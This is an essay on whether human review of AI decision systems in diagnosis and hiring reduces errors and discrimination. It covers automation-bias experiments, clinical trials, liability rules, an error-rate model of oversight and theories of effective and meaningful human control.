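Later work showed that training a program to predict a better target can also reveal needs that doctors overlook. Black patients often report more knee pain than White patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) trained a program to predict from X-rays how much pain patients reported, rather than what grade a radiologist would give. Its predictions accounted for 43% of the racial gap in pain, compared with 9% for the standard grades, which suggests that the X-rays contained signs related to pain that the grades missed.

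The problem recurs in language models, where it is harder to trace because nobody chose a single target for them. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases and varied only the description of who the patient was. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as rich, and mental health assessments more often for some groups of gay and transgender patients.

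### What doctors do with wrong advice

American law relies on doctors to catch many of these errors. Software that advises clinicians is exempt from the FDA's medical device rules if it meets four conditions, one of which is that it must be intended to let the clinician independently review the basis for its advice (Mondaq, *Ringing In The New Year With Digital Health*, 2026). The exemption makes sense only if clinicians who can review the advice usually notice when it is wrong.

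*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested how AI predictions affected diagnoses made by 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of hospital patients with breathing failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. An ordinary model's predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, but a deliberately biased model's lowered it by 11.3 points.

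Half the clinicians also saw an explanation, an image highlighting the parts of the X-ray the model had used. Some of these images made the bias almost obvious. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians who saw explanations still did 9.1 points worse than with no AI, and their small improvement over the group without explanations could have been due to chance.

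These results suggest that a hospital could harm one group of patients without noticing. Suppose a model is biased only for patients over 80, who make up a tenth of the hospital's patients, and that it affects clinicians as it did in the experiment. Accuracy would fall by 11.3 percentage points for patients over 80 and rise by 2.9 for everyone else. Average accuracy would still rise by about 1.5 points, so the hospital could report an improvement while its oldest patients got worse diagnoses. This is only an illustration, because Jabbour and colleagues' main results don't compare groups of patients.

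#### Experience helps, but not enough

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, using suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

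The experiment used no real AI, so *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying its figures directly to clinics. The radiologists also never rated the mammograms without suggestions, so the gap may partly reflect harder cases. But a smaller study with commercial software had a similar result. Ten people read mammograms first alone and then with the software. On the cancers the software missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% (AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*). Eye-tracking showed they also looked at these images slightly less carefully. The software's false alarms did much less harm, and readers were better at dismissing what it had wrongly flagged when they used it than when they worked alone.

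That difference matters for any group whose illness software tends to miss. A radiologist's review helps least with these missed cases, because the software has flagged nothing for the radiologist to question.

Training doesn't remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI could consult ChatGPT about invented patients. Doctors given a version with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those given a version without them.

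### Doctors working with newer models

Many experiments on how doctors respond to bad advice include far more errors than a good system would make. To find out whether doctors do better overall with a system's help, researchers have to let it give its real answers.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an early trial, from 2024, in which 50 doctors scored 76% on difficult cases with a language model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it weren't using it well.

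In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tried to fix this with a version of GPT-4 that diagnosed each case, compared its answer with the doctor's and criticised both. The 70 doctors scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when they gave their opinion before seeing the model's, and 85% when they saw the model's first. The model alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from the doctors using it.

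When the doctor went first, the doctor's diagnoses influenced the model's, so the two opinions weren't independent. In a sample of these cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model had gone first. Hospitals that want an independent second opinion shouldn't show the model the doctor's diagnoses.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, examined when doctors change their minds. Their system answered questions about skin disease and cited its sources. After seeing its answers, 46 doctors improved their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

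The citations affected both. When the system was wrong, doctors who had been right gave up their answer in 15 of 23 cases where a source seemed to support the system, but in only 2 of 25 where none did. A careful doctor should check the sources, and doing so often helped, but it failed when a source appeared to support a wrong answer.

In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), researchers gave 101 American doctors realistic requests for specialist advice. Doctors who could use GPT-5.4 wrote better treatment plans than those who couldn't use AI, but still scored below many AI systems working alone. The most common problem was that doctors left out good suggestions the model had made. If they had included everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and the model's own.

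| Study | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 trial with GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | About 90% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | About 87% |
| Jabbour and colleagues, ordinary model | 73.0% | 75.9% | Not given |
| Jabbour and colleagues, biased model | 73.0% | 61.7% | Not given |

*Average or median scores, which are comparable within a row but not between rows. The AI figure for Chanda and colleagues comes from the 192 questions that three doctors rated.*

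None of the main results in the table compare groups of patients. Chanda and colleagues break their results down by type of question and disease, but not by skin colour, although skin disease can look different on dark skin. So these trials are good evidence that AI can help doctors on average, but almost no evidence about whether it helps them equally with all their patients.

#### Results from real clinics

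The largest trial of AI in breast screening included comparisons between some groups of women. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, compared the usual reading by two radiologists with a system that used AI to decide whether one or two should read each scan and to mark suspicious areas for them. About 106,000 Swedish women took part. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and results were consistent across age groups and levels of breast density, according to Femtech Insider. Specificity was 98.5% both with and without AI. Cancer appeared between screenings in 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 without (HealthDay, 2026).

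This doesn't contradict the experiments with wrong suggestions. Readers can be bad at catching a system's misses and still find more cancers overall if the system finds many that they would have overlooked. Whether this holds for a particular group depends on how often the system misses that group's cancers.

Better decisions don't always make patients measurably healthier. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial with 9,691 patients in Kenya, whose clinicians worked with or without a language model. The clinicians with the model made better decisions, but treatment failed for 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of the other clinicians' patients, a difference that was not statistically significant (ReachMD). Doctors also don't always copy what a chatbot tells them. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers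 looked for signs of a chatbot's influence in doctors' notes and found no detectable change.

### Who answers for a wrong diagnosis?

#### The doctor

Liu and Wu, in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, note that current arrangements often put most of the liability on the individual clinician. In American and English law, a court normally asks whether the doctor gave the care a reasonably competent doctor would have given. Following a computer's advice doesn't by itself show that the doctor met this standard.

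A doctor risks liability whether they follow a program's advice or override it. A doctor who skips a standard test on the program's advice may be negligent if the patient turns out to have cancer. If the doctor instead overrides a correct warning, they have a defence as long as other competent doctors would have done the same, but the patient's lawyer can show the court a record of the warning. Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in 2019 that this gives doctors a reason to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway, which wastes much of its value.

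Jurors may see it slightly differently. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge invented cases in which a doctor's treatment had harmed a patient. Doctors who accepted an AI's advice to give standard care were judged more favorably than those who rejected it. But when the AI recommended unusual care, rejecting its advice did not similarly improve how doctors were judged.

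The standard of care can also change. In a study published in April 2026, an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis for 67% of emergency patients, compared with 55% for doctors. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the head of a medical AI company thinks failing to ask such models for a second opinion borders on "malpractice". The executive has an obvious interest in saying so, but if most doctors start to consult these models, courts may eventually expect all doctors to.

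How a hospital assigns responsibility for diagnoses could affect their accuracy. Liu and Wu gave 96 doctors in China ten cases with advice from GPT-5.2. Doctors who received no instructions about responsibility got 59% right, and those told that they were fully responsible got 60%. Doctors told that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers got 50%, though this drop could have been chance. A "dynamic" arrangement, which reminded doctors about responsibility when they disagreed with the AI, raised accuracy to 72%. Each group had only 24 doctors, so the experiment should be repeated before hospitals rely on it. But it doesn't support the idea that simply holding doctors responsible makes them better at checking the AI's advice.

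#### The hospital

A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of doctors it employs, and it may itself be negligent if it buys a program without checking that the program works for its patients. It can also notice discrimination much more easily than a doctor can because, like Ines's firm, it can compare results across groups. In 2024 the US health department adopted a rule requiring health providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce the risk of discrimination from such tools.

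#### The developer

Developers often say their software only advises and the doctor decides. Workday makes a similar argument about employers. Developers have a harder time arguing this when no doctor sees the result, which helps explain why the maker of IDx-DR accepted liability. Adding a doctor who rarely changes the output could therefore move the legal risk from the company to the doctor without making patients much safer.

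A new EU directive on product liability, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. Patients injured by defective software will be able to claim compensation from its maker without proving that anyone was careless, though they will still have to show that the software was defective and caused the harm.

A patient who sues over a missed cancer only has to prove what went wrong in her own case. The court does not need to ask whether the program misses cancer more often in women like her, so she could win compensation while the program continued to miss cancers in those other women.

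## Does a human overseer reduce discrimination?

*TechDispatch 2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), warns that adding a human does not by itself ensure better outcomes. Whether it helps depends on which of the system's mistakes the person catches and which new ones they make. Yet companies and governments often answer a charge of automated discrimination by pointing to the person who checks the output.

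### When checking adds mistakes

Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to invite someone to an interview, and suppose that each case has a right answer. An overseer who reverses a wrong answer makes it right, and one who reverses a right answer makes it wrong. Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the overseer reverses, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the overseer reverses by mistake. Then:

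final error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Here *e*(1 − *d*) is the rate of errors the overseer misses, and (1 − *e*)*f* is the rate of new errors the overseer introduces. Oversight lowers the overall error rate only if the overseer corrects more errors than they introduce, which means *ed* must be greater than (1 − *e*)*f*.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 5% of them wrong. A human overseer corrects 40% of the errors but also reverses 3% of the correct decisions. The overseer therefore fixes 20 errors and introduces about 29 new ones, raising the error rate from 5% to about 5.9%.

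A system that errs 5% of the time makes 19 correct decisions for every wrong one. To improve its results, an overseer must be more than 19 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a correct one. An overseer who reverses 3% of correct decisions, for example, must reverse more than 57% of wrong ones. If the system errs only 1% of the time, that ratio must exceed 99. Someone who improved an old system's results could therefore worsen those of a more accurate replacement.

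In practice, people sometimes trust automated systems too much and sometimes overrule them when they shouldn't. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) cites research on British police who thought a facial recognition system was right three times as often as it was, which would make them less likely to question a false match. It also cites a study of American judges who overruled software that predicted reoffending. If the judges had followed the software's recommendations, they would have jailed considerably fewer people with no loss of public safety.

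The formula counts all errors equally, though some may do much more harm than others. A doctor who catches two missed cancers and orders ten unnecessary scans has increased the total number of errors but may still have helped patients.

#### Two groups, one overseer

Human oversight can help on average and still increase inequality. This can happen when the system errs more often for one group and the overseer is also worse at spotting errors about that group, perhaps because the careers of people in it are less familiar.

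| | System's error rate | Errors caught | Correct outputs reversed | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5% | 50% | 1% | 3.45% |
| Group B | 10% | 20% | 1% | 8.9% |

*An invented example in which oversight helps both groups and widens the gap between them.*

With the overseer, the gap in error rates grows from 5 percentage points to 5.45, and group B's error rate goes from twice group A's to about 2.6 times. Removing the overseer would narrow the gap but leave both groups worse off, so it would not be an improvement on Thomsen's harm-based view. People in group B have a better complaint, which is that a different overseer might have caught more of the errors about them. If the overseer had caught 20% of the errors in group A and 50% in group B, the final error rates would have been 4.95% and 5.9%, a gap of only 0.95 percentage points.

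An employer choosing between overseers therefore needs *d* and *f* for each group.

### Suspicion is not the same as skill

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study tasks where people pick out a real signal from noise, like watching a radar screen for aircraft. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people looking for a system's errors. The theory separates *sensitivity*, which is how well someone can tell errors from correct outputs, from *response bias*, which is how readily they report an error when they see some sign of one.

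Both affect *d* and *f*. In the simplest version of the theory, the overseer from the first example could get any of these results with the same sensitivity, just by changing how readily they intervene:

| How readily the overseer intervenes | Errors caught | Correct outputs reversed | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctantly | 24% | 1% | 4.7% |
| As in the first example | 40% | 3% | 5.85% |
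| Readily | 64% | 10% | 11.3% |

*The same overseer at three levels of suspicion, with a system that errs 5% of the time.*

Telling this person to trust the machine less would more than double the system's error rate. They do best by rarely intervening, and even then they help only slightly. To do much better, they would need to get better at distinguishing the machine's errors from its correct decisions, for example by getting information the system lacks.

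Unfairness is harder to detect than inaccuracy because, as Langer and colleagues point out, the overseer first needs a standard of what is unfair. A recruiter reviewing the rejection of Ines, the engineer with the career gap, would find no error if the standard were that the program apply one rule to everybody. The rejection would be an error if the standard ruled out useless criteria that put women at a disadvantage. To apply that standard, though, the recruiter would need to know how other applicants had fared, and Ines's file doesn't contain that information.

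*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also treats monitoring as signal detection. It adds that overseers can miss cues because of a badly designed screen, too little time, or a lack of attention, motivation or training.

### When overseers know no more than the system

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany would correct a discriminatory system (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

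The researchers first needed applicants whose performance they could measure, so they recruited 528 members of the public. Participants did as many sums as they could in five minutes, averaging 61. They also played a trust game in which each borrowed 100 units of experimental money, worth €4.30, which grew to 300, and then chose how much to repay. On average they repaid 108.

The researchers trained two kinds of software on the results. The "generic" version used the applicants' gender and nationality, along with their age, education, income and a score for a short questionnaire that stood in for an interview. It strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The "fair" version did not use gender or nationality.

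Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire for the sums or to lend money to. The researchers assigned 460 of them to decide alone, 474 to get advice from the fair system and 477 to get advice from the generic one. The professionals earned more when the applicants they chose did better. The researchers explained in the instructions that relying on the generic system could lead them to discriminate and that relying on the fair one would not.

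#### The warning made no difference

The professionals followed the two systems equally often. Even when a system rated one applicant two grades above the other, they picked the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They also rated the two systems as equally fair.

Their own judgement didn't serve them well either. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the full report on the experiment, compare the applicants they chose with the ones the software recommended:

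| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring: sums done by chosen applicants | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Hiring: sums done by recommended applicants | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |
| Lending: units repaid by chosen applicants | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Lending: units repaid by recommended applicants | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

*Average results in the Commission's experiment.*

Professionals without AI did no better than chance, and AI advice didn't help. These figures probably overstate how well the software performs, because the researchers trained it on the same 528 people and did not set any aside for testing.

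#### The bias got through anyway

Without AI, and other things being equal, the professionals chose a woman over a man about 54% of the time, although 51% had said beforehand that they preferred male applicants. This preference for women disappeared with the fair system, and the generic system also moved choices towards men. The shorter paper describes the outcome as discrimination against women, but the full report finds a bias against women only among male professionals.

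The generic system also made professionals less likely to choose Italians. The effect was larger among Italian professionals, who had not discriminated by nationality when they decided alone. German professionals had favoured Germans from the start, and the fair system did not change that.

People who mostly disregarded the advice still absorbed some of its bias. A slight influence can change the overall result when it affects thousands of choices in the same direction. The professionals' own preferences mattered as much with AI as without it, which suggests that their biases and the software's added together. Where the two biases ran in opposite directions, as they did for women in this experiment, they could by chance partly cancel out.

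EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim. The second should be tested by comparing the professionals with the generic system acting alone, which would almost certainly have favoured men much more than they did. The professionals reduced the system's bias by ignoring most of its advice, but choosing at random would also have reduced it.

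The task was also artificial. Doing sums for five minutes isn't much like a job, and an experienced banker has no special insight into how a stranger will play a trust game. The professionals saw only six facts about each applicant, the same six the generic system had used, so they had no extra information to draw on. They also never learned how their choices had turned out. The experiment is good evidence that a warning and the power to overrule are not enough, but weaker evidence about a recruiter who can read a full CV and phone a referee.

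#### Equally qualified candidates

The best recent experiment on résumé screening used more realistic material and found a much stronger effect. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose three of five candidates to interview for jobs ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. Two candidates were White men, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and the fifth was an unqualified man included to disguise the experiment's purpose. Other people had rated the four qualified men's résumés about equally good, and the names and student societies on them indicated the men's race.

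The AI was simulated, so the researchers could control its bias. In the "moderate" condition, they based the recommendations on how often real language models preferred White candidates, or reversed those preferences. In the "severe" condition, the AI recommended candidates from only one group.

People chose White and non-White candidates equally often when they had no AI or when the AI recommended one candidate from each group. When the AI favoured either group, people favoured the same group up to 90% of the time. The recommendations influenced even some people who thought poorly of them. Kyra Wilson, who led the research, said in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that "unless bias is obvious", people were perfectly willing to accept it.

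Following the AI was reasonable in one way, because participants had to leave out one of four equally good men and the recommendation was as good a way to choose as any other. Nobody who followed it hired a worse candidate, so no single choice was an error that a careful overseer should have caught. The discrimination appeared only across many choices, and each participant saw just a few. This helps explain why people followed the AI much more closely than in the Commission's experiment, where applicants differed in education and income and the professionals had preferences about both.

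Real hiring has many near-ties between candidates. When an employer has 200 qualified applicants for 100 interviews, as Ines's firm does, almost every choice is a near-tie. A recruiter who lets the software decide all of these will reproduce its bias without ever accepting an unqualified person.

### When people bring something of their own

Two studies of real work are more encouraging. In both, people could do more than accept or reject what the software gave them.

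#### Calls about children at risk

American child protection agencies receive about four million calls a year about possible abuse or neglect and can't visit every family. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months.

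For about half the families, chosen at random, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score predicted how likely the authorities were to place the child in foster care within two years. It relied mostly on the family's past contact with the agency and did not use race or the allegation in the new call. The team heard the allegation before looking at the score, which it was free to ignore.

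Access to the score changed which families teams investigated, but not the share they investigated. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%. A broader index of harm, based on six kinds of hospital visit, fell by 0.05 standard deviations. This average change is small, but much of it came from a drop in the number of children with extremely high levels of harm.

The differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income were about half as large when teams had the score. This result is promising but uncertain, because the reductions were not statistically significant and only about 170 of the children were recorded as Black. The evidence about who got investigated was firmer. Without the score, teams investigated Black children much more often than other children, even when their risk was similar. With the score, they investigated low-scoring Black children significantly less often, at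 about the same rate as other low-scoring children. Grimon and Mills could not detect a resulting increase in harm.

The trial added an algorithm to human decisions, so it does not test what happens when a human is added to an algorithm. An agency could not legally let the score decide alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if it had. They conclude that teams with the score probably protected children better and treated groups more equally than the score alone would have. They estimate that the algorithm alone would have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income families. These conclusions are plausible, but they rest on modelling, whereas the evidence that giving people the score helps comes from random assignment.

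The teams' notes suggest how people and software complemented each other. With the score, workers appeared to talk more about who lived in the home and what had changed since the last call. The gains came mostly in complicated cases, including ones where workers said they were unsure. Grimon and Mills think the score may have saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, leaving them more attention for the new allegation. If someone with a long history got a high score after a call that described nothing illegal, the team could see that no visit was justified.

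#### Recruiters in Denmark

Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, employs recruiters who search about 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, software has also given them 100 suggested candidates for each job, which they can check or skip before searching for themselves. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 jobs over 27 months.

The measure of fairness was a parity ratio, the share of women in the database who were selected divided by the share of men who were. A ratio of 1 means women and men were equally likely to be selected, and a lower ratio means women were less likely to be selected.

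| How candidates reached the final list | Parity ratio |
|---|---|
| Software's top suggestions, with no human | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the suggestions | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who checked the suggestions | 0.854 |
| – from the suggestions | 0.791 |
| – from their own searches afterwards | 0.876 |

*Average monthly ratios at Jobindex, from Kaya and Bogers.*

Recruiters could not see candidates' names, photos or gender, so they weren't simply counting women, although they may have guessed gender from other details. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the software learned some of its bias from earlier years, when Jobindex showed names and photos.

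The finding that recruiters did better with software than without it may not show that the software helped, because recruiters chose when to check its suggestions, partly according to the industry and how difficult they thought the job was. If they checked them more often for office work than for plumbing, that alone could have raised the ratio. The comparison between recruiters and software is stronger because it can be made for the same jobs. Where recruiters checked the suggestions, the software's top choices had a ratio of 0.710, and the candidates recruiters finally contacted had a ratio of 0.854.

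Much of that improvement came from candidates the software had not suggested. If recruiters could only approve or reject its suggestions, the figure would have improved to about 0.791 and no further. An employer who gives reviewers a ready-made shortlist therefore prevents them from finding the women it left out.

The ratio also varied widely between occupations. For electricians it was 0.59, even when Kaya and Bogers counted only the CVs of people in that line of work, and for childcare, where most of the CVs belong to women, it was 0.73. For executive managers it was 1.39, so women were more likely than men to be contacted. One of the two researchers works for Jobindex. The company doesn't know who eventually got the jobs.

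### Why did people help in some studies and not in others?

The clearest difference is that some reviewers had information the system lacked. The Commission's professionals had only the information the generic system used, so they had no good way to tell its mistakes from its successes. The social workers had the new allegation, which was not an input to the algorithm, and the recruiters could search a whole database. In signal detection terms, such information raises sensitivity. Its absence also explains why human review so often fails when reviewers work from the same image or summary as the software.

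*Expertise* seems to help only when it concerns the decision at hand. In the Commission's experiment, 44% of the professionals had more than five years' experience, but not in the task they were given, which was predicting who is quick at arithmetic. In the résumé experiment, people with hiring experience were no better at resisting the AI's influence. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment software, mentions a study of 15 service companies in which the more often managers seemed to override a hiring test, the worse their employees were. Those managers presumably thought they knew better than the test, but on average they were wrong. The review still warns against concluding that less discretion is always better.

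Feedback lets people find out whether they know better than the algorithm. Walter worked on an online experiment that gave some people an explanation of a biased algorithm and others the results of their past decisions. The explanation helped more people recognise the bias, but their decisions did not improve on average. People who received feedback got better at both recognising the bias and making decisions. Walter concludes that recognising bad advice and correcting it are separate skills. This fits the Commission's experiment, in which telling people about the bias made no difference.

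Jobindex recruiters get feedback on how many of the people they contact respond positively, but they can learn almost nothing from it about whether they overlooked women. Their parity ratio still improved over the 27 months when they used the software's suggestions, and Kaya and Bogers suggest they were learning its strengths and weaknesses. But the software's top suggestions also became slightly more balanced, even though nobody retrained it, so a change in who was in the database may explain part of both trends.

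*Time* probably matters, though the evidence is indirect. Participants in the résumé experiment had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés, or less than 50 seconds per candidate. At Jobindex, the ratio rose as recruiters paid closer attention, from 0.734 for the candidates whose entries they saw, to 0.783 for those they clicked on and 0.854 for those they contacted. But the Colorado teams also had only minutes for each family. They may have coped because several people shared the work and had less of it to do with the score. The algorithm also improved equality more in larger teams.

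#### The overseer's own preferences

Even a well-informed overseer with plenty of time may not want to correct the system. In the Commission's experiment, Germans preferred Germans and Italians preferred Italians, and an overseer with such a preference will more readily accept a bias in favour of their own group than one against it. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer, and they did not seem willing to challenge its guidelines. If a company's past hiring favoured men and its software learned to do the same, overseers like these may think the software is correctly applying company policy.

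The professionals also thought they were better than software at judging "soft" qualities, such as how someone came across in an interview. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, report evidence against this from a field experiment on recruitment. The AI's assessments seemed to capture soft skills and potential that people overlooked, and they lacked several cognitive biases found in the human recruiters' assessments. Overseers' biases may therefore do the most damage in the part of the decision they most want to keep.

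Making people think about bias beforehand may help a little. Before showing participants any résumés, Wilson and colleagues gave some of them an implicit association test, a timed sorting task that measures how readily people connect race with social status. Taking the test first led participants to select candidates who did not fit the usual stereotype for a job 13% more often. But participants' scores on the test did not predict their choices, so the benefit may have come from the reminder rather than from anything they learned about themselves.

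A reminder about bias can also lead people to correct for it in the wrong direction. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 language models on matched résumés with names that suggested different races, and found that the direction of racial bias had reversed between generations of models. A recruiter who has learned to compensate for an old model's bias against Black applicants may keep doing so after the company upgrades to a model with the opposite bias, which would make the results less fair.

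## What makes human oversight effective, and what else is it for?

Counting errors is only one way to judge what human oversight adds. An appeal tribunal that upholds nearly every decision barely changes the error rate, but people would still object if a government abolished it, because they would lose the chance to be heard.

### Reasons for wanting a person

The legal scholars Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together? Human oversight as means to achieve fairness in the European AI Act governance*, connect oversight with fairness because a person may correct bias, be accountable for the outcome, or bring empathy to the decision. People also want someone to give reasons, hear appeals and treat them with respect. Most of these purposes don't require a person to be involved when the system acts, though some do.

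Someone can answer for an automated decision without taking part in it, by approving the system's use beforehand and taking responsibility for the results. Corrêa and colleagues point out that an AI system can't be liable in law, so oversight helps by putting a human in a position to be. But companies can be liable too, and PureGym's chief executive accepted responsibility for a door that no employee was operating.

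*Giving reasons* can also come later, as long as the system records what it did. The people who chose to penalise career gaps can explain why, and the record can show how many points Ines lost. A reviewer who approved her score without knowing how the program calculated it could explain it no better than the nurses in Arkansas, who blamed the computer.

*Hearing an appeal* after a decision helps only if it happens before the harm is permanent. Someone refused a loan can usually wait a few weeks, but a dying patient can't wait two years for an insurer to reconsider, and an appeal is too late for someone a drone has killed. An agency that wants to cut a person's care can avoid this problem by giving notice and continuing the care until the appeal is over.

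*Judgement* is needed when a rule gives a bad result in a case its makers didn't foresee, and *mercy* when the rule is right about someone but it would be better to spare them. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a teacher who learns that a failing student is looking after siblings at home and extends the student's deadlines. An appeal can allow for judgement or mercy if the result is reversible. Designers can also have the system pass doubtful cases to a person, but only if the system can identify them, and a program with no data about the siblings would have no basis for flagging the student's case.

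Human reviewers can discriminate in how they show mercy. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes the dilemma of officials such as judges and social workers, who have to treat everyone alike and also respond to each person's circumstances. If a reviewer sympathises more easily with people of the same background, those people will get most of the exceptions.

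*Showing respect* is the purpose for which it is hardest to say when a human is needed. Green cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. A designer can give people's interests equal weight, as Eidelson asks, months before any decision is made. But if respect requires someone to decide about the particular person, as Sparrow argues about killing in war, a human must be involved at the point of action and must pay attention. A recruiter who clicks "reject" without reading the application shows Ines no more respect than the program does, and a proper hearing a week later might show her more.

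A person must be present at the point of action only if respect requires an individual decision, or if a case might call for judgement or mercy and nobody could undo the result. Both conditions may hold for weapons aimed at people, but neither clearly holds for job applications.

### What an effective overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if the overseer has all of the following:

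- *Causal power.* The overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives only a "pseudo-option", and so does a workplace that ignores whatever the overseer decides.
- *Epistemic access.* The overseer knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would prevent it.
- *Self-control.* The overseer can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Someone who hasn't slept may not be able to, and neither may someone whose job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
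- *Fitting intentions.* The overseer wants to reduce the risks while taking proper account of everyone affected. A racist who supervises a university admissions system, and overrides it when it ranks people of colour highly, fails this condition.

On this account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is also morally responsible for managing the risk. An effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible person with the right intentions. A racist overseer who has the power and knowledge to do the job well is fully to blame for doing it badly.

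Sterz and colleagues say these conditions can be met to different degrees, and deliberately leave open how much of each is enough. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone reviewing university applications may only need to be able to disregard a recommendation and report the problem. The list is therefore more useful for identifying bad oversight than for certifying good oversight. For example, the professionals in the European Commission's hiring experiment could overrule the software, but had no good way to know when they should.

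The conditions also help explain why some common remedies can backfire. Requiring overseers to justify their decisions may make them more careful, but if they have to file a report only when they overrule the system, they may let bad results through. Giving one person two goals can have a similar effect. A recruiter who must prevent unfairness and also invite only the strongest candidates may think these goals conflict, especially if the software has scored women lower.

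### Control without a person in the loop

Sterz and colleagues' conditions describe an overseer, whereas "meaningful human control" is about people and machines together. The idea comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners argued that humans must stay in control of decisions to use force, and so remain morally responsible for them. The phrase won wide support before anyone had a detailed theory of what it meant.

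Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, developed one from the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza on free will. Fischer and Ravizza argue that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary physical causes. What matters is roughly whether they act from their own capacity to respond to reasons. A driver who swerves to avoid a child has this kind of control, and one who swerves during a seizure doesn't. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to things people do through machines, and set two necessary conditions:

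- *Tracking.* The system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about the place where it operates.
- *Tracing.* It must always be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one human who helped to design or operate it.

Being in the loop does not guarantee that a person controls the outcome or understands the machine. Someone whose whole job is to press a button when a light comes on has almost no control over what happens. Other operators may be able to influence one part of a process when a different part matters more morally, or may not understand what the machine can do.

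A system can also meet both conditions with nobody in the loop. Lift doors reopen when they touch an obstacle, so they respond to their designers' concern that people shouldn't be crushed. If the doors fail, an investigator can find out who designed, installed or neglected them. The Zaporizhzhia drone meets the tracing condition at best, because people chose to launch it but its software could not respond to the presence of civilians.

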